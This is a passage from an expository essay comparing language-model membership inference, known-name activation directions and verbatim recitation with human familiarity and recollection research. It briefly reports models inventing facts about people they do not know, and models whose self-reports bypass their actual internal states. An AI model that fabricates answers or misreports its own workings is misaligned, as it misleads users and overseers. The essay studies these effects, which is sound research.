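They also checked whether the model could recite the documents that were easiest to detect. Of the 1,000 documents with the highest scores in one attack, 713 had been in the training data, compared with about 500 expected by chance. But the model could not realistically reproduce any of them. Even for the one easiest to reproduce, it would take about 230,000 sampled continuations to have a 90% chance of getting the next 50 tokens right at least once. As in Orhan's experiments, exposure to a text was detectable even when the model could not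 recall it.

Orhan's nearly perfect result and this near-chance one came from very different training conditions. Orhan trained his models on 600 sentences at settings chosen for good memory and tested them straight afterwards. The largest model of Hayes and colleagues trained on about 20 billion tokens, with the documents in question scattered among tens of millions of others. Forgetting cannot fully explain the gap, since recognition in Orhan's model survived 100,000 further updates. But that model was trained on each sentence three times, again at settings chosen for memory. Ordinary pretraining probably leaves a smaller trace to begin with.

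In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how small this effect is. They used OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, developed by the Allen Institute for AI. The institute had published the data order for the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining, along with the resulting model. Banaei and colleagues repeated this stage with some of the data replaced. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents matched in type, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert. The published model, trained without the inserted documents, served as the comparison.

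For documents new to the model, one exposure lowered the loss on the inserted document by an average of 0.022 relative to its held-out partner, which makes each token about 2% more probable. The model's predictions improved more for the inserted document than for its partner in 85% of pairs. About 68% of the measured peak effect remained one to two thousand updates after the exposure, and about 19% remained after 12,000 to 16,000 updates. The learning rate fell to zero over the stage, so later documents left a smaller trace and lost less of it. At the end, early and late documents were about equally detectable.

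The average effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32, the most that Banaei and colleagues tried. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, they could detect 6% of scientific papers after one exposure, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight, although they had only about 100 pairs for each of the higher counts. They then put both models through the official post-training, and 89% of the average effect from a single exposure remained, so the trace survives post-training even if the assistant's answers change.

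Still, the test rarely identified individual inserted documents. Across all document types, the AUC was 0.767, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% the test detected only 3.8% of documents inserted once. The simple version of signal detection theory, which assumes two normal distributions with equal spread, would predict about 10% from that AUC, so it is too optimistic here. If 5% of the documents tested had been inserted, only about one in six "old" verdicts at this criterion would be correct. Short posts from question-and-answer websites were an exception, as the test detected about half of those inserted when that type of text had its own criterion.

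Detection is much more reliable when evidence from many documents is combined. Banaei and colleagues estimate that 13 matched pairs are enough for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data. A publisher might therefore be able to show that a developer had used its archive, but not that the developer had used any particular article. The publisher would need a reference model very similar to the suspected model, and comparable articles that were certainly not in the training data.

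### Predictable or seen

These results depend on reference models because the loss on a text reflects much more than exposure to it. Suppose someone wrote this office email this morning, so no model has trained on it: "I'm writing to let you know that Thursday's meeting has moved to 3 pm. Please let me know if you have any questions." Suppose also that a paragraph from the minutes of a parish council in 1911, full of rare surnames and old terms for drainage, appeared once in a model's training data. The model's loss might be 1.10 on the email and 3.58 on the minutes (these numbers are invented but plausible), even though it has seen only the minutes before.

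Judged by loss alone, the email is far more familiar than the minutes, so no loss threshold would accept the minutes and reject the email. The exposure lowered the loss on the minutes by only 0.02, from the 3.60 it would otherwise have been, whereas the gap between an easy text and a hard one is about 2.5. Even if every further exposure lowered the loss by as much as the first, it would take more than a hundred to bring the minutes down to the level of the email.

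A reference model that trained on neither text solves this problem. Its loss is 1.10 on the email and 3.60 on the minutes. Subtracting the investigated model's loss from these figures leaves zero for the email and 0.02 for the minutes, which ranks the texts correctly. Orhan instead chose at random which sentences the models studied, and gave the models a trace large enough to outweigh differences in difficulty.

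Banaei and colleagues tested the same documents with different aids to measure how much the reference matters. The last two columns of the table convert their AUCs with the formulas above, assuming equal numbers of old and new documents and normal distributions with equal spread.

| What the tester compares the loss with | AUC | d′ | Best share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (raw loss) | 0.519 | 0.07 | 51% |
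| The model's own expectations | 0.566 | 0.24 | 55% |
| An earlier version of the model, from before this stage | 0.603 | 0.37 | 57% |
| A model trained on the original data in another order | 0.745 | 0.93 | 68% |
| The same run without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 1.03 | 70% |

A model that answers a question about its own training has no reference model, so it can use only the methods in the first two rows. The second row is the most interesting for self-knowledge because it needs only information that the model itself computes. At each position, the model's probabilities determine an expected loss for the next token, which is low after "Please let me know if you have any" and high before a surname. The method compares each token's actual loss with its expected loss, so a surname does less to make the minutes look unfamiliar. This was the best method without a reference model that Banaei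 and colleagues tried, but it was still close to guessing.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes several substitutes that researchers have tried for a reference model. One divides the loss by the text's size after standard compression, because repetitive text compresses well. Another uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. The paper also warns that a reference model may itself have memorised the text. Its own method uses no probabilities. It gives the model the beginning of a document, collects many continuations and measures how much they overlap with the real one. This works with commercial models that show users only their output, but it has the same basic difficulty, since a model can continue the office email rather well without having seen it.

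### Comparison sets that gave the answer away

For a while, published results made membership inference without reference models look much easier than it is. In *SoK*, a critical review of the field, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) traced much of the apparent success to how researchers had assembled their test sets. Most developers don't disclose their training data, so researchers had to guess which texts were in it. They typically treated older Wikipedia articles or books as members, and texts from after the model's training cutoff as non-members.

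Old and new texts differ in ways unrelated to any model. Meeus and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts, with no access to a language model. It reached an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA, a popular benchmark made from Wikipedia articles about events. The most useful words were years, such as "2014" and "2023". One well-known attack had a reported AUC of 0.74 on the same benchmark, using a model with 30 billion weights.

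More careful matching did not necessarily help. One team had matched old and new additions to an online library of public-domain books by original publication date. The classifier still told them apart almost perfectly, using the library's standard notices at the beginning and end of each file. After Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of every book, the classifier's AUC was still 0.89. The equivalent mistake in a human experiment would be to print the studied words in blue and the new ones in black.

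It is better to use models whose developers set aside a random part of the data before training. Meeus and colleagues tried about nine older and newer attacks on such a model, Pythia with 6.9 billion weights, and none did meaningfully better than chance. This agrees with the first rows of the table above. It also means that high scores on the flawed benchmarks are weak evidence for any method. For example, Hallinan and colleagues report an AUC of up to 0.64 for GPT-3.5 on WikiMIA, but acknowledge that differences between the two periods may contribute to results on that benchmark.

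However, random selection brings back the problem of near-copies. According to Meeus and colleagues, earlier researchers found that a set-aside Wikipedia article shared on average about a third of its seven-word sequences with the training data. For computer code, the figure was about three quarters. If the overlapping texts are removed, the remaining ones are unusual, and the word-count classifier can again tell the two groups apart. Because of this overlap, *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls exact membership "a blurred target". Unclear membership may therefore explain part of the poor performance. It cannot explain all of it, because raw loss still did little better than chance after Banaei and colleagues removed documents with long verbatim overlaps.

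### Whether people make the same mistake

The psychology of recognition doesn't support a clean contrast in which human familiarity responds to past encounters and loss responds only to predictability. *A context noise model of episodic word recognition* (Dennis and Humphreys, 2001) sets out two explanations for errors on word tests. In item-noise models, the other words on the study list interfere. In context-noise models, the interference comes from the other contexts in which the person has met the test word. Someone tested on "coffee", for example, has met the word in kitchens, cafés and novels, and has to tell those contexts from the study list. Mandler's example of words that people had met only in the instructions is a case of context noise.

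Criss, Malmberg and Shiffrin (2011) examined the strict form of the theory, in which interference comes only from earlier encounters with the word itself and never from other words, however similar. There is evidence against this form. Criss and Shiffrin (2004) drew on two experiments of their own and on earlier work to argue that both sources of interference matter. Dye and Shiffrin separately varied the earlier contexts of words and the similarity of the words on the list, and their results suggest that each contributes independently. The comparison with language models requires only that encounters elsewhere contribute some interference. If they do, a person's familiarity with an item also mixes the effect of the exposure in question with everything else that makes the item familiar.

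The last sentence of the office email is an example of context noise. It has appeared in a vast number of messages, and a low loss on it correctly indicates that the model was trained on that sentence, but isn't evidence that the model was trained on the whole email.

For whole paragraphs, though, item noise seems the closer parallel. Membership covers the entire training set, so "yes" is correct even if the model was trained on a copy of the paragraph from another website. The misleading influence comes from different texts that resemble it. Banaei and colleagues observed this directly. Most of the text they inserted came from scientific papers, and the model's loss also fell by 0.042 on papers it had never trained on. Training on a particular paper lowered the loss on that paper by only a further 0.023. Someone who compared the new model with the old one without checking unseen papers could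 easily mistake the effect of training on the subject for the effect of training on the document.

People make a similar error when they study lists of related words. After a list like "bed, rest, awake, tired", many are sure that they also saw "sleep". In an experiment from *Context reinstatement increases true and false recognition of associated words*, participants accepted 86% of the words they had studied as familiar from the lists, but also 84% of the closely associated words they had not studied. They accepted such associated words only 10% of the time when they had not studied the related list, so a general tendency to accept common words doesn't explain the errors. Studying the related words made an unseen one seem familiar, much as training on some papers made others more predictable.

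People lack a reference model too. A person has no copy of herself that skipped the study list, yet people do well on recognition tests. She can, however, use context. Criss and Shiffrin argue that successful recognition requires a match with memory for both the item and its context. Someone deciding whether "coffee" was on the list she read this morning can think back to that list, and so discount some of the familiarity that comes from years of drinking it. Loss has no separate component for context. It combines every reason a text is predictable into a single number, from which the effect of one occasion can't be isolated.

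But most laboratory tests ask people about a particular list, while a membership question covers all of the model's training data. The human equivalent would be to ask an office worker whether she has ever in her career received this exact email about moving Thursday's meeting to 3 pm. Unless she recollected receiving it, she would, like the model, have little to go on except how ordinary it sounds.

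## Familiarity with a subject: signals for known and unknown names

A text or a subject can be familiar. An article about Chopin is familiar to someone who has read it before, while Chopin himself is familiar to anyone who knows about him, whichever articles they have read. A membership question concerns one text, but researchers looking inside language models for something like familiarity have mostly found signals about subjects.

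### Directions for known and unknown names

The best-known finding comes from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied why a chat model sometimes declines to answer a question about an unknown person and sometimes makes up an answer. The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had two sizes of the open model Gemma 2 fill in facts about each one. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest.

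They then looked for a difference in the model's activations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, its activations. A single number in the list is hard to interpret because it usually plays a part in many unrelated computations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite the list in a more readable form. It approximates the list x as

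x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … ,

where b is constant, each d is a fixed list of numbers called a direction, and each a is the amount of that direction in x. Training minimises

(squared error of the approximation) + λ · (number of amounts that are not zero),

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The autoencoder has many more directions than x has numbers, but the second term makes each active direction costly, so only a few are active at any token. These often correspond to something that a person can name, such as a topic or a sentiment.

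For each direction, Ferrando and colleagues took the share of known names on which it was active and subtracted the share of unknown names. A direction that was active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. They calculated this score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the direction with the highest minimum score across the four categories. To find the direction for unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. In the smaller model, with 2 billion weights, the scores peaked around the ninth layer. The known-name direction was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-name direction on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

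To test whether the model uses these directions, they added a large multiple of one to the activations at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's question, a technique called steering:

new x = x + α · d.

Without any steering, the chat version of the smaller model refused to answer some of 100 questions about unknown names. With the unknown-name direction added, it refused nearly all 100, and it also declined to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

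The directions also affect how the model looks up facts. Attention heads are components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and some carry facts from a name to the place where the model answers. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention even to known names.

Ferrando and colleagues found both directions using autoencoders trained on the pretrained model, which had never learned to refuse. They suggest that post-training used a distinction already present in the model.

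### Recognising a name and retrieving a fact

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. Features that promote a "can't answer" reply appear to be active by default when a user asks a question, and features for known names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it had no record of him. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the known-name features, it named a seemingly random sport instead.

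The same mechanism can explain some invented answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Several known-name features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough, the model refused to answer. It had apparently recognised the name but could not retrieve a paper. They caution that they had to change the features greatly to get these effects, and that strengthening the unknown-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. They take this to mean that they have found only part of the mechanism.

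In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) say that recognising an entity and retrieving information about it appear to be separate mechanisms. They say this while discussing Lindsey's work and did not test it themselves. The two mechanisms can't be fully independent, because steering with the unknown-name direction weakened the heads that carry facts.

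This separation only partly resembles the one between familiarity and recollection. The model failed to retrieve a paper's title, which is a general fact. Recollection would mean retrieving something about an occasion when the model was trained on Karpathy's name. In Tulving's terms, both of the model's mechanisms belong with semantic memory.

Recognizing a name also seems to require much less than reliably knowing facts about it. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion weights on athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each group had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Before the model began its answer, he measured how concentrated its activity was in a few units. The better of his two measures separated famous from invented names with an AUC of at least 0.95 in every model and every group.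 It separated famous from obscure names about as well, so the signal does not depend on something odd about the invented ones.

Brzezinka then asked each model "Who is …?" five times for every athlete. Under a strict standard, which also penalised some answers for being cut off, the smallest model got all five answers right for none of the 42 famous athletes. The three larger models did so for 2, 10 and 19. Even the smallest model had a nearly perfect signal for famous names, but it had almost no reliable facts about them.

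The signal also had little effect on whether the models answered. Of 2,520 responses about athletes, two thirds of which concerned obscure or invented people, only two were refusals. These models seem to answer by default. The evidence comes from a single preprint by one author. It compares stars with unknowns, so it is unclear how well the signal would work for names in between.

### Reading frequency from a model's representations

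A model presumably comes to know a name because many training documents mention it. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, examined this link in three open models. They looked at how each model gets from a subject to a related object, for example from Miles Davis to the trumpet. For some relations, a simple formula approximates the model's whole computation:

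o ≈ W·s + b,

where s stands for the activations at the subject, o for those from which the model predicts the object, and W and b are the same for every pair in the relation. To check a formula, they used it to edit the representation of Miles Davis so that the model would predict the guitar instead. The share of such edits that succeeded is a measure of how well the formula describes the model.

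This share rose with the number of times the subject and object appeared together in the training data (a correlation of 0.82). It was consistently high once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for one model, 2,000 for another and 4,000 for the smallest. This held regardless of when in pretraining a relation reached that number. A model can also correctly state facts that appeared much less often in its training data. One model named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although each star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. The formula worked poorly for this relation, however.

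Merullo and colleagues then trained a separate statistical program to estimate how often a term such as "The Beatles" occurred in the model's training data, using measures of how well the formula worked. About 70% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, and the average error corresponds to a factor of about eight. When the program had only the model's accuracy and the probabilities the model gave to the correct answers, the average error corresponds to a factor of about 67. Estimates of how often two terms occurred together were barely better than guessing the average.

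Individual estimates could be far off. In one test, the program estimated counts for a model whose data it had not been fitted to. "Princess Diana" occurred 27,094 times in that model's training data, but the program estimated 5,826 from the fact that she was Prince William's mother and 131 from the same fact about Prince Harry. Such a method can give a rough idea of how much a model's training data contained about a subject, but one more article with ten mentions of Diana would raise the true count by only 0.04%, which is far smaller than these errors.

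### Why a known name does not reveal a known text

Language models have a signal for names they know, and this signal affects what they say, but these findings may not show that the models can recognise their training data.

The first premise is true, but neither experiment checked which documents were in the training data. Ferrando and colleagues defined "known" by whether the model could answer questions, and Brzezinka by whether a person or place is famous. Brzezinka chose obscure villages and minor writers because the models almost certainly could not describe them, but the training data may well have included web pages about them. A name can therefore count as unknown even if the model was trained on a text about it.

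Steering supports the second premise for refusals, since changing the signal changes the answer. A correlation alone would not have been enough, as Tang and colleagues showed. They trained models to report the activity of one of their own units, and the reports closely matched the true values. But when the researchers replaced the value while the model was running, the reports often did not change to match, which means that the models had been computing their reports from something else. The researchers call this "causal bypass".

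The evidence is weaker when the question is about the model's own knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller model yes-or-no questions that began "Are you sure you know…" and ended with a name. It tended to answer yes even for unknown names. Steering shifted its answers in the expected direction, but only slightly.

Even if both premises were fully true, the conclusion would not follow. Suppose a newspaper published an article this morning about an exhibition of Chopin's letters, so no model has been trained on it. Suppose also that a model's training data included, once, the parish minutes of 1911, which mention a drainage surveyor called Amos Threlkeld, whose name occurs nowhere else. The model's known-name signal would very probably be active for Chopin and inactive for Threlkeld. Anyone who took the signal as evidence that a text was in the training data would wrongly conclude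 that the model had been trained on the article and not on the minutes.

A better signal for names would not solve this problem. Suppose an older article about Chopin was in the training data and opens with the same sentence as this morning's. A language model's activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so at "Chopin" in the opening sentence they are identical for both articles, and no signal read there can distinguish them. The activations differ once the texts do, but none of these studies tested whether the known-name directions respond to membership in the training data at those later tokens.

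The causal claim holds only if one training text leaves a trace in the weights, that trace produces the signal, and the signal affects the answer. Steering tests only the last step. To test the first two directly, researchers could train models on different numbers of texts about invented people and measure when the known-name direction becomes active.

If the signal is strong for a name, the training data probably contained a good deal about that person. An assistant that relied on the signal could give this more modest answer with some justification. Anyone could guess this about Chopin without looking inside the model. The signal would be more useful for a moderately well-known name, if it still works for such names.

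### Names that became famous overnight

People can also mistake one source of familiarity for another. In *Becoming Famous Overnight*, Jacoby, Brown and colleagues (1989) had students read aloud a list of names such as Sebastian Weisdorf. Half of the names appeared once and half appeared four times. Either immediately or a day later, the students judged whether various names were famous. Before this test, the experimenters reminded them that nobody on the list was famous, so a student who remembered reading a name there could conclude that it wasn't famous. The table shows how often the students called each type of name famous.

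| Type of name | Immediate test | Test after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Famous | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Not famous, new | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Not famous, read once | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Not famous, read four times | 0.03 | 0.08 |

On the immediate test, students were less likely to call a name famous if they had read it, because they could recall the list. A day later, names they had read once were called famous twice as often as new names. Jacoby and colleagues concluded that the names still seemed familiar but the students could no longer recollect why. The increase for these names is more striking because the students were also more cautious by then and called fewer new names famous.

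In another experiment, the list contained the names of both famous and unknown people, and the students were supposed to ignore whether they had read a name, but could not. Reading an unknown name raised the share of "famous" judgements from 0.23 to 0.32, and reading a famous one raised it from 0.63 to 0.74. Jacoby and colleagues point out that, to correct for this effect, a student would have to know how familiar the name would have seemed if she had not just read it. A reference model provides this kind of comparison for a language model's loss.

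The students mistook recently read names for famous ones. Treating a model's known-name signal as evidence that it encountered a particular text is the reverse mistake. In both cases, the signal has several possible causes and doesn't show which one produced it. But a single reading was enough to change the students' judgements, while none of the studies of known-name signals tested whether one training document can change the signal. If it usually can't, a model would be less prone to false fame than people are, but its signal would also be useless for detecting a single exposure.

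The students could also judge a name by recollecting where they had met it. In a further experiment, with a longer list and an immediate test, students who judged only fame mistook 38% of the unknown names they had read for famous ones, compared with 32% of new unknown names. Students who also had to say after each fame judgement whether the name had been on the list made this mistake with only 20% of the names they had read and 23% of the new ones. They recognised only a quarter of the names they had read. Jacoby and colleagues still conclude that the students who judged only fame made some of their errors because they did not try to recollect where they had met a name, not because they had completely forgotten. Asking a language model about an earlier encounter with a name helps only if its weights contain something about that encounter that it can retrieve.

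## Recollection: recalling content and recalling an encounter

The students in the fame experiments could correct a false impression of fame by recollecting that the name was on the list. A language model that could recollect in this sense would have some detail of a training occasion in its weights, and could use that detail to answer whether a text was in its training data. Researchers have mostly tested for the weaker ability to recite a text. Whether reciting counts as recollection depends on what recollection is and how it contributes to recognition, and psychologists still dispute both.

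### Two processes or one strength

Yonelinas (2002), in *The Nature of Recollection and Familiarity*, reviewed 30 years of research on dual-process theories, which, like Mandler's, combine familiarity and recollection. Yonelinas had stated his own version as a formula in *Receiver-Operating Characteristics in Recognition Memory* (1994):

P("old" | old) = R + (1 − R) · P(familiarity exceeds the criterion).

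R is the probability that a person recollects something about having studied the item. If she does, she says "old" with high confidence. If she doesn't, she may still say "old" because the item is familiar enough. With the two normal distributions of equal spread from simple signal detection theory, the formula becomes

hit rate = R + (1 − R) · Φ(d′ − c) and false-alarm rate = Φ(−c).

R does not appear in the false-alarm rate because new items were never studied, so there is nothing about studying them to recollect. The table shows what recollection adds for a reader whose d′ is 1.

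| Criterion c | False alarms | Hits from familiarity alone | Hits with R = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lenient) | 50% | 84% | 89% |
| 1 | 16% | 50% | 65% |
| 2 (strict) | 2% | 16% | 41% |

Recollection adds 5 percentage points at the lenient criterion and 25 at the strict one. Psychologists can measure hit and false-alarm rates at every criterion in a single test by asking people how sure they are. Counting only the surest "old" responses gives a strict criterion, and adding less confident ones gives more lenient criteria. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each criterion gives the response curve, or receiver operating characteristic.

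Converting both rates with Φ⁻¹ gives a straight line with a slope of 1 when recognition depends on familiarity alone. Recollection raises the strict end of the line more than the lenient end, so the slope falls. Several experiments that Yonelinas reviewed had slopes of about 0.7 or 0.8.

The rival account explains these slopes by memory strength alone. It assumes that studying strengthens some items much more than others, so old items vary more in strength than new ones. If the strengths of old items have a mean of μ and spread σ times as widely as those of new items, the hit rate is Φ((μ − c)/σ) and the slope is 1/σ. John Wixted compared the two accounts in *Dual-process theory and signal-detection theory of recognition memory* (2007) and concluded that both describe response curves accurately. They are hard to tell apart in the table, where the strength account with μ = 1.69 and σ = 1.38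 gives the same hit rates as R = 0.3 in the top and bottom rows, and 69% instead of 65% in the middle one.

Tests give better evidence when they vary how useful recollection is. Yonelinas had people study two lists, then asked them whether a word was in List 1 or, in other trials, whether it was in List 2. Someone who recollects seeing "coffee" in List 1 accepts it only when the question names List 1, while someone who merely finds it familiar tends to accept it either way. R, the probability of recollection, is the share of words that people accept when the question names the right list, minus the share they accept when it names the wrong one. If these shares are 70% and 30%, R is 0.4. The remaining 0.6 of the words are not recollected, so familiarity exceeds the criterion for 0.3/0.6, or half, of the words.

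Shortening the lists raised R, left familiarity relatively unchanged and lowered the slope. Giving people longer to study each word raised both R and familiarity without changing the slope. Both results fit the formula.

Familiarity helps little when people have to tell word pairs they studied from rearranged pairs, because they have seen all the words. The formula then predicts a nearly straight response curve even without the conversion, whereas a single normally distributed strength predicts a bowed one. *Recollection and Familiarity* (Yonelinas, Aly and colleagues, 2010) reports that the curves were nearly straight and that well over 50 experiments have replicated this flattening. *Recognition memory for source and occurrence* (Quamme, Frederick and colleagues, 2002) describes earlier findings similarly. The dual-process account does better than the single-strength account when familiarity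 can't help, and about as well when it can.

Wixted, by contrast, found that studies directly comparing the accounts almost unanimously favoured signal detection theory. *Recollection and familiarity support auditory working memory* acknowledges that the theory's defenders can also drop the assumption of normal distributions. *Recollection Is a Continuous Process* raises another objection, that recollection comes in degrees. Yonelinas and colleagues reply that their model allows this and requires only that people recollect nothing useful about some of the items they studied.

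A theory with a single strength can also accept that recollection exists. *In Defense of the Signal Detection Interpretation of Remember/Know Judgments* (Wixted and Stretch, 2004) proposes that every recognition decision draws on both recollection and familiarity. *Forgetting tracked by recognition of pictures* treats the two models as alternative descriptions of the same data. The results with word pairs seem to favour two processes, but *A meta-analysis of event-related potential correlates of recognition memory* notes that behavioural experiments alone have not settled the question.

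This dispute bears on whether a language model with one graded signal and no separate recollection process would differ from people in this respect. It would if people have two processes, but not if they judge a single graded strength.

Response curves offer one way to look for a second process, such as recollection, in models. At a strict criterion, Banaei and colleagues detected fewer of the documents inserted once than two normal distributions with equal variance would predict. A second process would help most at strict criteria, so it should have raised the figure above that prediction. The shortfall is slight evidence against such a process, but the test pooled types of text that differ greatly in how detectable they are, which could also have lowered the figure.

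Both accounts accept that people can retrieve details of an event. A reader who remembers the train can describe it, whether her "yes" came from two processes or from one combined strength. Asking what models can retrieve is therefore more useful than asking how many processes they have.

### Reciting a text

Verbatim recall is the obvious candidate for a counterpart to recollection in language models. Given the first half of a text, a model may produce the second half word for word. This meets even the strict definition of recollection, because the second half is not in the prompt.

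But these are details of the text, not of the occasion. Brainerd and colleagues make a similar distinction within recollection, as *Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?* explains. Target recollection vividly brings back the studied item, while context recollection brings back its circumstances. A reader who recalls the exact wording of our paragraph has target recollection, and if she recalls the train, she has context recollection. A model that recites the paragraph shows at most a counterpart of target recollection.

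Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, nevertheless use the word "recollect" for one kind of recitation. They studied Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. A training passage counted as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They divided the memorised passages into three categories:

- Recitation, for passages with at least six duplicates in the training data, such as software licences and Bible quotations.
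- Reconstruction, for passages that follow a simple template, either a repeated phrase or a rising series of numbers.
- Recollection, for all other memorised passages.

Prashanth and colleagues took the names from everyday talk about human memory, in which a person may recollect a fragment of something after a single exposure. Recollection made up 4.49% of the memorised passages in the smallest model and 11.34% in the largest. Its share also grew more than any other category's during the largest model's training. Three statistical models, one for each category, were better than a single model for all passages at predicting which passages the language model had memorised. They conclude that the categories reflect real differences.

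The differences may be real, but recollection is defined only by exclusion. A passage falls into this category if it had fewer than six duplicates and did not fit either template. The model need not have retained anything about the occasion on which it encountered the passage. The category also contains many legal and liturgical texts, which are probably common on the web. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that the model memorised small differences between versions, such as two translations of a prayer. Huang and colleagues had already found that most seemingly rare texts that a Pythia model could recite were variants of other texts or followed templates.

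### Guessing and recalling

If recollection were a separate process, it might show in the model's activity during recitation. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) looked for it in attention weights, the numbers that set how much information an attention head copies from one token to another. For a 64-token passage, one head's weights form a 64-by-64 grid. They treated these grids as pictures, in which a repeated phrase appears as a diagonal line.

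They then trained image-recognition networks to sort passages into categories from the grids alone. The categories were those of Prashanth and colleagues, plus one for passages the model had not memorised. If a network often confuses two categories, the model probably attends to passages from both in much the same way. For each category they calculated an F1 score, which is high only if the network finds most of the passages that belong there and includes few that don't. They judged each set of categories by its lowest score, so that good results in one category could not make up for poor results in another.

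With the four categories, the lowest score was 64.7%, for recollection. Dentan and colleagues tried 54 sets of categories, and the best had only three: non-memorised passages, "guess" for memorised passages whose continuation largely follows from the prompt, and "recall" for all other memorised passages. The lowest score in that set was 89.0%. Sorting into three categories is easier than sorting into four, but the three still score higher after adjusting for this. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfect sorting is 100, they score about 84 and the original four about 53.

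Most of the improvement came from no longer separating passages by their number of copies. When Dentan and colleagues kept the original definition of reconstruction and merged recitation with recollection, the lowest score was already 87.7%. They conclude that recollection is not a distinct form of memorisation, and that memorising a text after only a few exposures may be an illusion.

The evidence supports Dentan and colleagues' first conclusion better than their second. A model may retrieve a passage in the same way whether it trained on three copies or a thousand, but this doesn't show that three copies are never enough. The first conclusion is also limited because attention is only part of the network, and the difference could lie in the other layers, which also process the copied information. In addition, they looked for patterns that can classify passages but did not alter those patterns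 to see whether the recitation changed.

Their result does support one distinction within verbatim recall, between inferring the continuation from the prompt and retrieving it from the weights. Similarly, one reader might complete a cliché she has never read in that form, while another completes a line from a poem she knows. This distinction isn't the same as the one between familiarity and recollection, because neither process includes a judgement about whether the model has encountered the text before.

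### Completing text outside the training data

Reciting a text may not amount to recollecting it, and it does not prove that the text was in the training data either. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token passages whose second half the models could produce from the first. They then removed these passages from the data and trained new models from scratch on the rest. The new models still completed about 40% of the removed passages.

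The filter had removed only exact copies, so the data still contained near-copies or shorter pieces of many passages. Other passages were simple patterns, such as counting, which a model can continue without having trained on those passages. When stricter filters also removed approximate matches, the share fell to about 1%.

Liu and colleagues then did the reverse and taught models to complete texts that, by a common definition, were not in their training data, such as a blog post published that day. The definition counts a text as part of the data only if the two share a sequence of at least n tokens. One method was to train the model on many fragments of the post, all shorter than n tokens. The post did not count as part of the data, but the model could recite it. Liu and colleagues point out that nobody could have made the fragments without having the whole post. The information was in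 the training data, although a search for matching sequences would have missed it.

If an assistant recites our paragraph, then either the paragraph is easy to predict or its wording was therefore in the data in some form. When the paragraph is long and unusual, reciting it is strong evidence that the wording was in the data. But the wording could have come from a copy on another site, a review that quotes it, or several partial quotations. The recitation is the same in each case, so it doesn't identify the document.

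A failure to recite the paragraph would prove even less about whether the model had been trained on it. Hayes and colleagues found that their model was practically unable to reproduce the documents they could most easily detect as training data. Developers may also prevent recitation.

In *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025) found that by May 2024 OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 no longer reproduced newspaper articles word for word, as they had in the evidence for a lawsuit. They thought later training or output filters were the likely reason. Their method requires the model under investigation to produce much less text. A small reference model picks out words that are hard to predict from the rest of a passage. The tester hides these one at a time and asks the model under investigation to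 fill them in. If it restores at least two, the passage counts as memorised.

They tested this on passages from popular books, which they assumed the models had memorised, and from books published after the models' training. For GPT-4, about 82% of the passages the method flagged came from the popular books. When they asked GPT-4 to continue the passages instead, the figure was 57%, hardly better than chance. Both methods found about 64% of the passages from popular books. The results were weaker for newspaper articles, where hiding words worked better for GPT-4 but continuation worked better for GPT-3.5.

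A surprising word is hard to guess from the passage, but the model may know it from elsewhere. One of the hidden words was "Silmarils", in a passage by Tolkien that also mentions Morgoth. A model could restore it after training on encyclopaedia articles about Tolkien's world, without training on the book. For the same reason, the method probably looks better on the popular books chosen than it would on obscure ones.

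The name "Threlkeld" in the parish minutes avoids this problem because it occurs nowhere else. A model that could restore it would almost certainly have trained on the minutes. But a model probably couldn't restore the name after one exposure, and if it did, the tester would still need to know that the name is unique to conclude that the model had trained on the minutes.

### Recognising facts and producing them

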